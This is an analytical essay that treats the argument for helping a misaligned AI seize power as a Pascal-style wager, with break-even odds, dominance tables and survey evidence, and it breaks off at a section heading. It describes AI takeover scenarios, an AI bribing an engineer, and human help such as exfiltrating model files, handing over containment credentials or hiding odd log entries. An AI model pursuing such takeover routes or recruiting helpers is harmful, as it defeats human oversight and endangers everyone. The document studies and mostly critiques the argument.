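# The argument for siding with the "inevitable" AI winner, examined as a Pascal-style wager

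## The argument and the ideas it borrows from Pascal

Much of the writing on the risks of artificial intelligence is about the possibility that an AI system will take power from the people who built it, and most of that writing is about how to prevent this. According to a less common and odder argument, a selfish person should help the AI if prevention looks hopeless, because people who side with the winner early will fare better once it is in charge. The argument has the same structure as Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century case for betting on the existence of God, so this report calls it "the wager".

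In this report, a misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues goals its makers and users do not want. It need not be malicious. It may, for example, have learned to score well on its tests rather than do the job the tests were meant to measure. An AI victory means that a misaligned AI takes lasting control from humans, whether or not humans survive. A helper is a person who knowingly assists such an AI in the hope of personal benefit, so someone merely tricked into assisting does not count. A refuser is a person who declines to help.

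### The premises

Set out in steps, the wager runs as follows.

1. A misaligned AI will probably win.
2. If it wins, it will treat helpers better than refusers.
3. If it loses, having helped will cost a person little.
4. One person's choice does not change who wins.

Therefore a person who cares only about their own future should help.

The conclusion is about prudence, so a person could accept every step and still refuse to help on moral grounds. The first premise is a claim about probability, the second and third are claims about payoffs, and the fourth is about the link between what a person does and how the world turns out. Popular versions often replace "probably" with "inevitably", which simplifies the argument. If an AI victory were certain, nobody would need to worry about the consequences of backing a loser, and premise 3 would be unnecessary. The argument would then depend almost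 entirely on premise 2, because an AI that treated everyone alike after winning would give nobody a selfish reason to help it, however certain its victory.

An AI would want human helpers because people own the computers it runs on, guard the buildings, supply the electricity, hold the passwords and sign the contracts. An emergency shutdown that only an authorised person can trigger is no protection if that person has changed sides. A helper could also copy the system's files to an outside machine, rent computing power under a real name, or lie to an investigator. Such help is most useful to an AI that is still weak, and much less useful to one that already runs its own factories and power stations. The AI's need for help is also in tension with premise 4, since the most useful help improves its chances of winning.

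### Acts, states and expected utility

Decision theory, the study of rational choice, has terms for describing arguments of this kind. Suppose a driver is deciding whether to buy a £5 parking ticket, and the fine for parking without one is £60. The driver's options, buying or not buying, are called acts. The states are the possible conditions the driver doesn't control, which here are that an inspector comes past or that none does. Each combination of an act and a state gives an outcome, and a utility is a number for how much the driver values that outcome. Here the utility can be the money lost, written as a negative number.

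| | Inspector comes | No inspector |
|---|---|---|
| Buy a ticket | −5 | −5 |
| Do not buy | −60 | 0 |

One act dominates another if it is at least as good in every state and better in at least one. Neither act dominates here, because buying is better if the inspector comes and worse if not, so the driver needs a probability for each state. An act's expected utility is the sum of its utilities in each state, each multiplied by the probability of that state. Suppose the inspector comes on one day in ten. Not buying then has an expected utility of (0.1 × −60) + (0.9 × 0) = −6, while buying has a certain utility of −5, so the driver should buy. If the inspector comes on one day in twenty, the expected utility of not buying is −3, and the driver should not buy. The two acts are equally good if the inspector comes on one day in twelve, when both have an expected utility of −5.

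This calculation requires the states to be independent of what the person does, a condition that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* states when it introduces the theory. For example, a ticket on the dashboard doesn't affect whether inspectors come. According to Premise 4, a helper likewise has no effect on whether the AI wins.

### Pascal's three arguments

Blaise Pascal, a French mathematician and an early student of probability, left his argument among the notes for the *Pensées*, a book he never finished. Earlier philosophers had tried to prove that God exists, but Pascal thought that reason could not settle the matter and asked which way a person should bet. The philosopher Ian Hacking called Pascal's reasoning "the first well-understood contribution to decision theory". In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alan Hájek finds three main arguments mixed together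 in the notes, each concluding that a person should wager for God.

Pascal's first argument hardly depends on probabilities. "If you gain, you gain all; if you lose, you lose nothing," he wrote. If God exists, the person who wagered for God gains everything and the person who wagered against suffers misery; if God does not exist, both carry on as before. Hájek calls this pattern superdominance. One act superdominates another when its worst outcome is at least as good as the other's best, and in at least one state it is strictly better. Taking a parking ticket would superdominate going without if the council gave tickets away. A driver with a free ticket would lose nothing whatever happened, while a driver without one would at best lose nothing and at worst be fined £60. Only a driver certain that no inspector would come could be indifferent. Likewise, the argument gives no reason to wager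 for God to a strict atheist, who assigns God's existence a probability of zero.

The weak point is the word "nothing". Pascal saw this and imagined an opponent who replies, "I may perhaps wager too much." A religious life takes time and rules out some pleasures, and if God does not exist, the believer has given these up without gaining anything. Superdominance fails if wagering for God involves any such loss.

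The second argument therefore takes the stake into account. Pascal supposed that the chances of winning and losing were equal and measured the prize in lives. If a person stakes one life on an even chance of winning two, the expected return is 0.5 × 2 = 1 life, which equals the stake, so it is reasonable either to play or to decline. With a prize of three lives, the expected return is 1.5, and declining would be imprudent. Salvation offers far more than three. The arithmetic is sound, but the even chance is hard to defend, and Hacking called it "a monstrous premiss". Not knowing whether something is true does not make its probability one half. A lottery ticket either wins or loses, for example, but nobody concludes from this that its chance of winning is one half.

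The third argument, the one philosophers usually mean by "Pascal's wager", makes the exact probability irrelevant. Let the reward for a correct wager on God be infinite, let every other outcome have some finite value, and let *p* be any probability of God's existence above zero. The expected utility of wagering for God is then

∞ × *p* + (a finite value) × (1 − *p*) = ∞,

while the expected utility of wagering against is finite. A one-in-a-billion chance does as well as an even one. By the same reasoning, if the penalty for parking without a ticket were infinitely bad, the driver should pay any finite price for a ticket in a street that inspectors almost never visit. Infinite prizes cause serious trouble of their own, but the step from premises to conclusion is short and looks hard to fault.

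The case for helping an AI can take any of these forms. Someone who thinks a person loses nothing by making a friendly gesture towards a future ruler relies on superdominance. Someone who accepts that helping requires a sacrifice, but thinks the odds and the reward justify it, relies on expectation. The four premises describe this version, with ordinary finite payoffs and a high probability of AI victory. Someone who imagines an AI able to grant endless life or inflict endless suffering is using Pascal's third argument and no longer needs premise 1, because any chance at all is enough.

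Unlike the AI version, Pascal's wager asks for belief, which people cannot simply choose, though his readers still argue about whether "wager for God" means to believe or only to take steps towards believing. The AI version asks only for acts, which are easier but leave evidence. Pascal could also take the independence condition for granted, because no human bet affects whether God exists. The best-known objection to Pascal is that there are many possible gods, who might reward different bets. The same objection applies to the AI version if there is more than one possible winner.

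### Do people reason this way?

Park and Tegmark (2023), in *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment*, study why people fail to unite against a common threat. They name two attitudes close to the wager's premises. "Collaborationists" believe that they will personally benefit if the adversary takes over, and "defeatists" believe that the takeover is inevitable whatever they do. The adversary in the paper is a human movement of companies and their allies who want to deploy AI without limits. It is opposed by a "pro-human movement" that wants AI to assist workers, not replace them.

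In the model, each member of the pro-human movement decides whether to pay a cost *c* so that the movement can unite, which raises its chance of winning from *q*₀ to *q*₁. Let *B* be what victory is worth to that member over all future years, with later years counting for less. The member gains from paying only if

*B* × (*q*₁ − *q*₀) > *c*.

For a collaborationist, *B* is negative, so the left side is negative and the member would block unity even if it were free. A defeatist may value victory highly but thinks the other side is so strong that *q*₀ and *q*₁ are both close to zero. Their difference is then also close to zero, so the member keeps the money.

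The wager draws on both defeatism and collaborationism but differs from each. Defeatism alone gives a person a reason not to resist, but no reason to join the adversary. Collaborationism does give a reason to join, but in the model the individual benefits from the adversary's victory whether or not they contributed to it. Under the wager, the reward depends on what the individual did. Someone might therefore dread an AI victory and help in ways that don't change its likelihood, just to be counted among the helpers afterwards.

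Park and Tegmark also offered real examples, but these fit the wager less well than the definitions do because neither person is betting on the gratitude of a future AI. One is the computer scientist Rich Sutton, who argued in a talk on "AI succession" that humans should embrace their replacement by "greater beings" and "give them every advantage". He was arguing about what would be good for the world and mentioned no reward for himself. Another is the AI specialist paid up to $900,000 a year for work that replaces other people's jobs. This person does gain, but the money comes now, from a human employer under a contract.

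Sutton's talk points to a wider group of people who might assist a misaligned AI and whom the wager does not describe. Some could simply share its goal. If an AI proposed to end war by seizing every nuclear weapon, a few generals and politicians might think that a good exchange. Others could care about the AI itself, as a friend or partner, and back whatever it wanted. In a July 2025 survey of 2,189 British adults aged 16 to 75, Ipsos (2025) found that 11% had used AI as a companion or as someone to talk with, including 22% of those under 35. These figures make attachment a more plausible motive, though talking to a chatbot is far from committing treason for one. People who act from conviction or attachment are not helpers in the sense defined above, and a calculation about rewards is unlikely to affect whether they assist the AI.

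The clearest sign of Pascal-style reasoning among the general public is the half-serious joke that people should be polite to chatbots in case robots take over. TechRadar's *Are you polite to ChatGPT?* reports a December 2024 survey of 510 people in the United States and 518 in the United Kingdom, conducted by TechRadar's publisher, Future. Among people who used AI, 67% of Americans and 71% of Britons said they were always polite to it. Of these polite users, 18% in the United States and 17% in the United Kingdom gave a possible robot uprising as their reason.

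The article overstates the result when it says that 12% "of respondents" are polite because they fear an uprising. Eighteen per cent of 67% is 12%, and so is 17% of 71%, so the figure describes only people who use AI, who made up 51% of the Americans and 45% of the Britons. As a share of everyone surveyed, those who are polite out of fear make up about 6% in the United States and 5% in the United Kingdom, or roughly 60 people out of 1,028. The wording of the question may have inflated even that number. The two reasons that TechRadar reported, good manners and fear of an uprising, add up to 100% in each country, which suggests that respondents had to pick one or the other. People who say "please" to get a better answer would have had no option that fit, and such people are common, since 36% of the adults in the Ipsos survey thought that polite language made a helpful answer more likely.

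More people agree when the question is broader. In an online Talker Research poll of 2,000 Americans in June 2024, 39% thought that people's past behaviour towards AI would one day count in some way. That belief is close to premise 2, though vague, and the respondents were paid volunteers from a panel, not a random sample. When asked why they were polite to AI, 68% of polite users said that it was "just my way".

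More recent surveys give clearer evidence of how many people are polite to AI than of how many do it out of fear. A YouGov study of more than 12,000 AI users in 17 countries, from June and July 2025, found that 43% regularly say "please" or "thank you", according to KTVZ's *Americans, Danes and Swedes are the least polite to AI, survey finds*, but the report doesn't break down their motives. In Britain the share is 70%, according to Moore's *70% of Brits say please or thank you when speaking to AI* (2026). In a 2026 poll of 2,000 American office workers who use AI, 86% said they do so, including 27% who do it every time, according to Talker Research. One of those workers hoped to be "remembered positively when our robot overlords take over", which Scripps News classed as "survival humor" in *Most office workers say please and thank you to AI*.

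Even the respondents who mean it are risking very little. Typing "please" takes a second. The electricity to process it does cost money, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has put the total at "tens of millions of dollars well spent", but the company pays that bill. For the user, even the faintest suspicion that a future AI might keep records is enough to justify being polite. Helping an AI take power is far riskier. An engineer who smuggles a system's files out of a laboratory, or hands over the credentials that keep it contained, risks dismissal, prosecution and prison if humans stay in charge. Someone's willingness to type "please" on the chance of an AI's goodwill doesn't show that they would take those risks for it.

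## The decision table and the odds at which helping pays

Like the driver's choice about the parking ticket, the wager fits into a table with two acts and two states. The person helps the AI or refuses, and the AI wins or loses. "Loses" covers any future without an AI victory, including one in which no misaligned AI ever tries to take over. Each letter stands for how good an outcome is for the person choosing.

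| | AI wins | AI loses |
|---|---|---|
| Help | *a* | *c* |
| Refuse | *b* | *d* |

These payoffs count only the person's own future, and they are utilities, not sums of money. The textbook chapter *Decision Theory* illustrates the difference with someone who has no money and needs exactly $1 for the bus home on a cold night. A stranger offers either a dollar or a coin flip that pays $2.02 on heads. The flip is worth $1.01 on average, but the certain dollar is the sensible choice, because the first dollar buys a ride home and the second buys very little. Each extra dollar is usually worth a little less to a person than the one before, so an AI that offered two billion pounds instead of one billion would not double the value of its reward.

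### Deriving the rule

If the AI wins, a helper gets *a* and a refuser gets *b*. The difference, *g* = *a* − *b*, is the reward gap. If the AI loses, the refuser gets *d* and the helper gets *c*, and *h* = *d* − *c* is the penalty gap. Let *p* be the person's own probability that the AI will win. The expected utilities are then

helping: *pa* + (1 − *p*)*c*

refusing: *pb* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

Subtracting the second line from the first gives the expected gain from helping:

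*p*(*a* − *b*) − (1 − *p*)(*d* − *c*) = *pg* − (1 − *p*)*h*.

Helping is therefore the better bet if *pg* is greater than (1 − *p*)*h*. Multiplying out the right-hand side gives *pg* > *h* − *ph*, and adding *ph* to both sides gives *p*(*g* + *h*) > *h*. As long as both gaps are positive, dividing by their sum leaves

*p* > *h*/(*g* + *h*).

The fraction on the right is the break-even odds, the probability of AI victory above which helping has the higher expected payoff. In the parking example, buying a ticket leaves the driver £55 better off if the inspector comes and £5 worse off if not, so the break-even probability is 5/(55 + 5), or one in twelve, which matches the earlier result.

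Suppose an engineer could copy a misaligned system's files to an outside machine. A conviction would lower the engineer's utility by 200 units, and the chance of conviction if the AI loses is one in five, so the penalty gap is 0.2 × 200 = 40. The reward gap is 100. These values are invented, since nobody knows the real ones. They give break-even odds of 40/140, or about 0.29. If the engineer thinks the AI has a 0.6 chance of winning, helping has an expected gain of (0.6 × 100) − (0.4 × 40) = 44. If the engineer puts the chance at 0.2, helping has an expected loss of 12. With these payoffs, a one-in-three chance of the AI winning is enough to favor helping, even though the AI would probably lose.

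Medical researchers have derived the same rule for when a doctor should treat a patient who might have a disease. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) sets out the classic version. The benefit *B* is how much better a sick patient does with treatment than without it, and the harm *H* is how much worse a healthy patient does with it. Treatment is the better choice when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + *B*/*H*), which is the break-even formula with *B* in place of *g* and *H* in place of *h*. Doctors have not widely adopted the rule, because its thresholds typically seem implausibly far from the ones they apply in practice.

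Pascal had the idea much earlier. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* restate a cryptic sentence of his about fair bets as an equation in which the stake divided by the possible net gain equals the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. The engineer stakes 40 to gain 100, a ratio of 0.4, so the bet is fair when the chance of winning is about 0.29 and the chance of losing is about 0.71.

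### Why the badness of an AI victory cancels out

The formula doesn't depend on whether an AI victory would be good or bad. Here are two sets of payoffs for the engineer, one where an AI victory is grim and one where it is pleasant.

| | AI wins (grim) | AI wins (pleasant) | AI loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help | 0 | 300 | 60 |
| Refuse | −100 | 200 | 100 |

With *p* at 0.6, helping has an expected utility of 24 and refusing has −20 under the grim payoffs. Under the pleasant payoffs, the figures are 204 and 160. The engineer's prospects are far better in the pleasant case, but helping still gains 44 over refusing because the reward gap is 100 in both cases.

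In the grim case, the engineer does worse after an AI victory, even with the reward, than after an AI defeat with the penalty. The engineer should hope that the AI loses but, by the rule, should still help it. The wager therefore differs from an argument that AI rule would be good, and dreading an AI victory is not enough to dismiss it. The cancellation holds only if the engineer's help leaves *p* unchanged. If helping made the AI more likely to win, the fall from 60 to 0 would count against helping.

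If an AI victory killed everyone, helpers and refusers would fare the same. The reward gap would be zero and the break-even odds would be *h*/*h* = 1, so no probability of AI victory could make helping the better bet.

### How the threshold moves

Since the formula can also be written as 1/(1 + *g*/*h*), only the ratio of the two gaps affects the break-even odds.

| Reward gap | Break-even odds |
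|---|---|
| 19 times the penalty gap | 0.05 |
| 9 times the penalty gap | 0.10 |
| 2.5 times the penalty gap (the engineer) | 0.29 |
| Equal to the penalty gap | 0.50 |
| One third of the penalty gap | 0.75 |

Medical statisticians also work backwards from a threshold to the values it implies. According to *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, treating patients once their risk of disease reaches 5% implies that leaving the disease untreated is 19 times worse than treating someone needlessly. Similarly, anyone willing to help an AI with a 5% chance of winning must think the reward gap is at least 19 times the penalty gap. For the engineer, that would require a reward gap of at least 760, not 100.

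A person who thinks an AI victory is at least as likely as not needs much less precision, because helping is then the better bet whenever the reward gap is larger than the penalty gap. *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, by Hájek and Jackson, describes a similar version of Pascal's wager from the philosopher Michael Rota, who argues that a person should wager on Christianity if they give it a probability of at least 0.5. Rota puts no numbers on the outcomes and requires only that wagering for God be much better than not wagering if God exists, and at most slightly worse if God does not. These conditions match the first three premises of the AI wager almost exactly. Such rough comparisons are easier to defend than invented utilities, but they don't help someone who thinks the AI will probably lose.

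The rule also doesn't always give an answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the view that, when the evidence is poor, a reasonable person may hold a range of probabilities instead of a single figure. If an engineer could say only that the chance of AI victory lies between 0.1 and 0.5, helping would lose 26 at the bottom of the range and gain 30 at the top. The break-even odds fall inside that range, so the engineer could not use the table to decide whether to help.

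"Help" and "refuse" also each cover many different acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists a standard complaint that Pascal's table needs more rows, since there may be more than one way to wager for God and God may reward them differently. The engineer, for instance, might do the AI a small favour, such as not reporting an odd log entry. If the reward gap for this favour is 10 and the penalty gap is 2, the break-even odds are 2/12, or about 0.17. When *p* is 0.2, the favour gains 0.4 while copying the files loses 12. Copying the files is the best of the three options only when *p* is above roughly 0.30, slightly higher than its own break-even odds, because it must beat the favour as well as refusal. A fuller table would also separate people who merely decline to help from people who fight the AI, who might do worse than anyone if it won.

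### Payment, being spared and escaping punishment

An AI could create a reward gap of 100 by rewarding its helpers, sparing them from harm that everyone else suffers, or punishing people who refused to help. These versions differ in how people would fare if the AI ignored who had helped it.

| Version | Helper | Refuser | Everyone, if the AI took no notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | 100 | 0 | 0 |
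| Being spared | 0 | −100 | −100 |
| Escaping punishment | 0 | −100 | 0 |

In the payment version, the refuser misses a bonus but is otherwise no worse off. In the sparing version, the AI's ordinary activities harm people, perhaps because it takes over their land and power supplies, but it spares helpers. In the punishment version, the AI deliberately hurts refusers it would otherwise have left alone. All three give the engineer the same break-even odds of 0.29, but each requires a victorious AI to do something different, and it might be willing to do one and not another.

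Two of them have parallels in international politics. Schweller (1994), in *Bandwagoning for Profit*, studied why states join the stronger side in a conflict, which political scientists call bandwagoning. Earlier scholars had treated it as giving in to a threat, much as a person might help an AI to be spared. Schweller argued that states usually do it for gain and need not be under threat. Some free-ride on other states' efforts and collect what Schweller called "unearned spoils". A person whose help doesn't affect who wins is hoping for something similar.

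Pascal's own table fits more than one version of the wager. If God exists, a person who wagers against him gets "misery", and readers disagree about how bad this is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Hacking, who takes it to mean damnation, and others who treat it as either infinitely or only finitely bad. Hájek and Jackson doubt the infinite reading, because Pascal wrote that God's justice to the outcast is "less vast" than God's mercy towards the elect. On their reading, the argument relies mainly on the infinite reward, which puts Pascal closer to the payment version.

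The punishment version of the AI wager is better known than the other two because of a thought experiment called Roko's basilisk. In 2010 a user named Roko argued on the community blog LessWrong that a powerful future AI would have an incentive to torture people who had imagined it but had not worked to create it. According to LessWrong's *Roko’s basilisk*, most readers rejected the argument, mainly because an AI that already existed would gain nothing by carrying out the threat.

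A blog post, *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Roko's Basilisk* (2025), combines payment and punishment in one formula. Cooperating with the AI has a cost, whoever wins. If the AI comes to exist, it rewards those who cooperated and punishes those who did not. Cooperating is then the better bet if

*p* × (reward + punishment) > cost.

This is the break-even rule in another form. Suppose the reward is worth 90, the punishment takes away 50 and the cost is 40. Helping is then worthwhile only if *p* is above 40/140, or about 0.29, the same threshold as the engineer's. The reward gap is 100 rather than 140, the sum of the reward and punishment, because the helper bears the cost even if the AI wins.

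### What "inevitable" does to the table

If an AI victory is certain, *p* equals 1 and 1 − *p* equals 0. The "AI loses" column then drops out, and the risks of prison and disgrace seem to drop out with it. Any positive reward gap is enough to make helping the better choice.

If the AI is certain to win, the harms of helping it vanish only if they depend on it losing. Djulbegovic and colleagues consider a medical case with the same structure, in which a doctor must decide whether a patient who has had a blood clot should stay on a drug that prevents more. They treat the patient's tendency to clot as certain, so harm to people without the condition drops out. The drug can still cause serious bleeding, which the doctor must weigh against the clots it prevents. Helpers of an AI face similar harms. An engineer might go to prison years before the AI wins, and the victory would not give back the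 time served. If prison counted as a loss of 120 and the eventual reward were worth 100 more than a refuser's treatment, the reward gap would be −20, and the engineer should refuse even with the AI certain to win.

People also use "inevitable" for things they think are only very likely, and the difference matters when the penalty is severe. If the penalty gap were 30 times the reward gap, the break-even odds would be 30/31, or about 0.97. Someone 95% sure of an AI victory should then refuse, although they might well call it inevitable.

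### What the table leaves out

The table uses the same *p* in both rows, which assumes that one person's help does not change who wins. That assumption is harder to defend if many people reason the same way. *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Roko's Basilisk* points out that as more people believe the AI is inevitable, more of them cooperate, which makes its arrival more likely.

The table also has only one column for an AI victory. A rival AI might win instead and treat the first AI's helpers as enemies, and the human groups that might win could differ just as much in how they treated those helpers. Each possible victor would need its own column with its own payoffs.

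The value of *a* includes a reward that the helper has not yet received. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a sufficiently powerful AI would have no reason to honour a bargain it made when it was weak. Any doubt that the AI will deliver the reward shrinks the reward gap and raises the break-even odds.

The break-even formula also assumes that helping leaves a person worse off if the AI loses. If the penalty gap were zero, a person who could hope for any reward would do at least as well by helping in both columns, and would not need to estimate *p*.

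## When helping is better whoever wins

An argument that doesn't need an estimate of *p* is attractive because the chance of an AI victory is hard to estimate and people disagree widely about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with a magician's coin, which might be fair, biased, two-headed or two-tailed. A correct bet pays $1 and a wrong one pays nothing, but anyone who bets on heads gets an extra $1 however the coin lands. A bet on heads therefore pays $2 or $1, and a bet on tails pays $1 or nothing, so heads is the better bet even for someone who knows nothing about the coin.

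Arguments of this kind also need less information about payoffs. The textbook chapter *Ranking* explains them with ordinal utilities, numbers that show which outcomes a person prefers but not by how much. If helping an AI were better whoever won, it wouldn't matter that the engineer's reward gap of 100 and penalty gap of 40 are invented. The argument would also work for the engineer who could only put *p* between 0.1 and 0.5.

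### Four kinds of dominance

Dominance and superdominance each have a stricter form. The table applies all four kinds to helping and refusing, with ordinary dominance labeled "weak dominance". As before, the helper's payoff is *a* if the AI wins and *c* if it loses, and the refuser's payoffs in the same two cases are *b* and *d*.

| Kind | Helping compared with refusing | Condition |
|---|---|---|
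| Weak dominance | Never worse, and better in at least one column | *g* ≥ 0 and *h* ≤ 0, not both zero |
| Strict dominance | Better in both columns | *g* > 0 and *h* < 0 |
| Superdominance | Its worst result is at least as good as refusing's best, and it is better in at least one column | The lower of *a* and *c* is at least the higher of *b* and *d*, and *a* > *b* or *c* > *d* |
| Superduperdominance | Its worst result is better than refusing's best | The lower of *a* and *c* is above the higher of *b* and *d* |

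Weak and strict dominance compare the two acts one column at a time. The other two compare results across columns, so they also depend on whether life after an AI victory is better or worse than life after its defeat.

In the wager, helpers get a reward if the AI wins, so helping is weakly dominant as long as they lose nothing by it if the AI loses. It is strictly dominant only if they also gain from helping when the AI loses.

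### What a helper could lose if the AI loses

The most obvious loss is liberty, since a court might send the engineer to prison. The engineer could also lose money through legal fees, dismissal and years without a comparable salary. Standing is easier to lose than either, because colleagues and friends can shun someone they merely suspect. Even a helper whom nobody ever suspects may feel ashamed and lose self-respect.

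Perfect secrecy would remove most of these losses, but it is hard to combine with a reward. The AI has to know who helped it, and if it loses, investigators may search its records for the same information.

Pascal's imagined opponent similarly worried about wagering too much. Pascal replied that the believer gives up only "poisonous pleasures, glory and luxury" and becomes "faithful, humble, grateful, generous, a sincere friend, truthful". A believer would therefore gain in this life even if God did not exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a fourth wager, an argument from superduperdominance. The argument is valid, but its premise is open to doubt. Pascal himself admitted that religious practice "will deaden your acuteness" (*vous abêtira*, literally "will make you a beast").

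A much older argument also relies on a benefit in this life. Finnigan, in *The Buddha's Lucky Throw and Pascal's Wager*, examines a Buddhist text that advises villagers to accept karmic rebirth, the doctrine that a person's conduct shapes their next life. If the doctrine is true, those who accept it can expect a happy rebirth because they will behave well. If it is false, the wise will still praise them for their conduct and censure those who deny rebirth and behave badly. Accepting the doctrine therefore seems better either way. Finnigan objects that people who deny rebirth can behave just as well and earn the same praise. If they do, the two choices have equal payoffs, so neither dominates.

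Helping a misaligned AI tends to have the opposite side effects. Someone who helps in secret has to deceive colleagues, and someone who helps openly can expect censure. To gain even if the AI loses, a helper needs some other benefit, such as payment in advance. Suppose the AI gives the engineer money worth 50 units to keep whoever wins. The penalty gap falls from 40 to −10, and helping appears to dominate strictly. But the engineer is then taking a bribe, and the offer's appeal no longer depends on a future ruler's gratitude.

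Even this dominance is partly an artifact of averaging. The penalty gap of 40 comes from a one-in-five chance of a conviction that would carry a 200-unit penalty for the engineer. Splitting the "AI loses" column into conviction and no conviction shows the two outcomes separately.

| | AI wins | AI loses, investigators good enough to convict | AI loses, investigators not good enough |
|---|---|---|---|
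| Help, with 50 in advance | 50 | −50 | 150 |
| Refuse | −100 | 100 | 100 |

Helping is much worse in the middle column, so it does not dominate. The bribe may still be a good bet, but only because conviction is unlikely, which is a judgement about probability. An argument that avoids probabilities works only if helping is harmless in every case where the AI loses.

### Four cases

The tables below start from the engineer's grim payoffs, in which a refuser gets −100 if the AI wins and 100 if it loses. In the first table, the help is secret and requires no sacrifice.

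| Secret, costless help | AI wins | AI loses |
|---|---|---|
| Help | 0 | 100 |
| Refuse | −100 | 100 |

Helping weakly dominates refusing when it leaves the engineer better off if the AI wins and makes no difference otherwise. A purely selfish engineer then has no reason to refuse. Saying "please" to a chatbot comes close to this case, but help that an AI could use to take power rarely does.

The second table restores the engineer's expected punishment.

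| Help that humans punish | AI wins | AI loses |
|---|---|---|
| Help | 0 | 60 |
| Refuse | −100 | 100 |

Now neither act dominates. The wager can still hold, but the engineer must again use the break-even odds of 0.29 and defend an estimate of *p*.

In the third table the AI kills everyone, an outcome set here at −300.

| An AI that kills everyone | AI wins | AI loses |
|---|---|---|
| Help | −300 | 60 |
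| Refuse | −300 | 100 |

Here refusing weakly dominates helping. If the help were secret and required no sacrifice as well, the two acts would tie in both columns, so neither would dominate. An engineer unsure what the AI would do could use three columns: it spares helpers, it kills everyone, or it loses. Help that required no sacrifice would still weakly dominate refusing, because it would be better in the first column and tie in the other two. The possibility of extinction therefore makes the reward less likely but doesn't defeat the dominance argument for such help.

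In the fourth case, a person counts harm to others among their own payoffs. The wager appeals to self-interest, but few people are indifferent to everyone else, and a utility can include whatever a person values. Suppose an engineer helps in secret and escapes suspicion only because a colleague takes the blame. The table shows one engineer who loses 30 units of utility because of this and another who loses 120.

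| Help that harms a colleague | AI wins | AI loses |
|---|---|---|
| Help, minding by 30 | −30 | 70 |
| Help, minding by 120 | −120 | −20 |
| Refuse | −100 | 100 |

For the first engineer, neither act dominates, and helping is the better bet if *p* is above 0.30. For the second, refusing strictly dominates, so helping would not be justified even if the AI were certain to win. In general, if the harm weighs *m* units whoever wins, the reward gap is 100 − *m* and the penalty gap is *m*, so the break-even probability is *m*/100. If *m* exceeds 100, refusing is better whoever wins.

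The two engineers can disagree and both be rational. *Ranking* makes the same point with two students on the night before an exam. Both follow the same rule, but the one who loves parties and doesn't mind a C should go out, while the one who needs high grades should study. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists a similar objection to Pascal, that his table may not suit everyone because salvation may appeal more to some people than to others.

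Caring about others can sometimes strengthen the case for helping. Suppose the engineer's children would suffer under AI rule, which the engineer counts as a loss of 500 units. If the AI would treat the children the same whether or not the engineer helps, the reward gap stays at 100. If it would also spare a helper's children, the reward gap rises to 600. With the original penalty gap of 40, the break-even odds then fall from 0.29 to about 0.06, so a devoted parent could have a stronger reason to help than someone with no family.

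### Why superdominance is harder to achieve

Superdominance means that every result of helping is at least as good as every result of refusing. When it holds, helping cannot be the worse bet even if it changes who wins, which weak dominance does not guarantee. But even help that is secret and requires no sacrifice is usually not superdominant. Here are three versions of life under the AI, each with a reward gap of 100. In all of them, everyone gets 100 if the AI loses.

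| Life under the AI | Helper | Refuser | Does helping superdominate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grim | 0 | −100 | No |
| Mixed | 150 | 50 | Yes |
| Pleasant | 300 | 200 | No |

If helping requires no sacrifice, it weakly dominates refusing in all three versions, but it superdominates only in the mixed one. In the grim version, a refuser gets 100 if humans win, which is more than the 0 that a rewarded helper gets if the AI wins. Superdominance fails whenever a refuser does better if humans win than a rewarded helper does if the AI wins. In the pleasant version, a refuser gets 200 if the AI wins, which is more than the 100 that a helper gets if humans win.

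Help that requires no sacrifice superdominates refusal only if an AI victory leaves helpers at least as well off as a human victory would, and refusers no better off. Pascal's first table fits this pattern because salvation is better than ordinary life and misery is worse. Sparing helpers from a general disaster would be enough only if their lives were as good as they would have been without the disaster. Someone who expects even favoured humans to live worse under a misaligned AI than in a free society cannot use the argument.

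### Hájek's criticism

Even where superdominance holds, it may not determine what a rational person must do. Hájek's *Blaise and Bayes* (2012) strengthens Pascal's first argument in two ways that fit the original text and concludes that it is still invalid. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the chapter considers increasingly strong forms of superdominance and finds that none makes an act rationally required.

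Superdominance fails to persuade a strict atheist because, as Finnigan explains, giving God's existence a probability of zero removes that column from the table and leaves a tie. Superduperdominance allows no ties. If the magician's extra payment for betting on heads were $2, heads would pay at least $2 and tails at most $1, so even a person certain that the coin was two-tailed should bet on heads.

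In the AI wager, the strict atheist's counterpart is someone certain that no misaligned AI will ever win. Few people can claim to be certain of this, so the criticism gives hardly anyone a reason to dismiss the argument. It does show that help requiring no sacrifice has an advantage only if *p* is above zero, and that the advantage is very small when *p* is. If the AI has a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning, giving such help in secret gains the engineer only 0.001 × 100 = 0.1 units. A one-in-2,000 chance of the 200-unit conviction would cancel that gain.

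### Other rules that ignore probabilities

Someone without a dominance argument could still try to avoid probabilities by using a cruder rule. *Ranking* describes two such rules. Under maximin, a person chooses the act with the least bad worst result, and under maximax, the act with the best possible result. The two rules lead to different choices with the engineer's original penalty.

| Life under the AI | Maximin | Maximax |
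|---|---|---|
| Grim | Help | Refuse |
| Pleasant | Refuse | Help |

Under the grim payoffs, maximin favours helping because the worst a helper can get is 0, while a refuser might get −100. But it would still favour helping if the AI had a one-in-a-million chance of winning, and the engineer would then be accepting an almost certain loss of 40 units to guard against a remote danger. Maximax ignores probabilities too, so a gambler who followed it should, as the chapter points out, back a drunk, three-legged horse if it offers the largest payout.

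Most help that would matter to an AI seeking power carries some risk of punishment or disgrace, so its payoffs resemble those in the second table more than those in the first. A person considering such help has to estimate how likely the AI is to win.

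## The assumption that the odds are fixed

The wager can rely on a single estimate of the AI's chances of winning only if helping the AI does not change them. Both the break-even rule and the dominance argument for secret help that requires no sacrifice depend on this fixed-odds assumption.

### How dominance reasoning goes wrong

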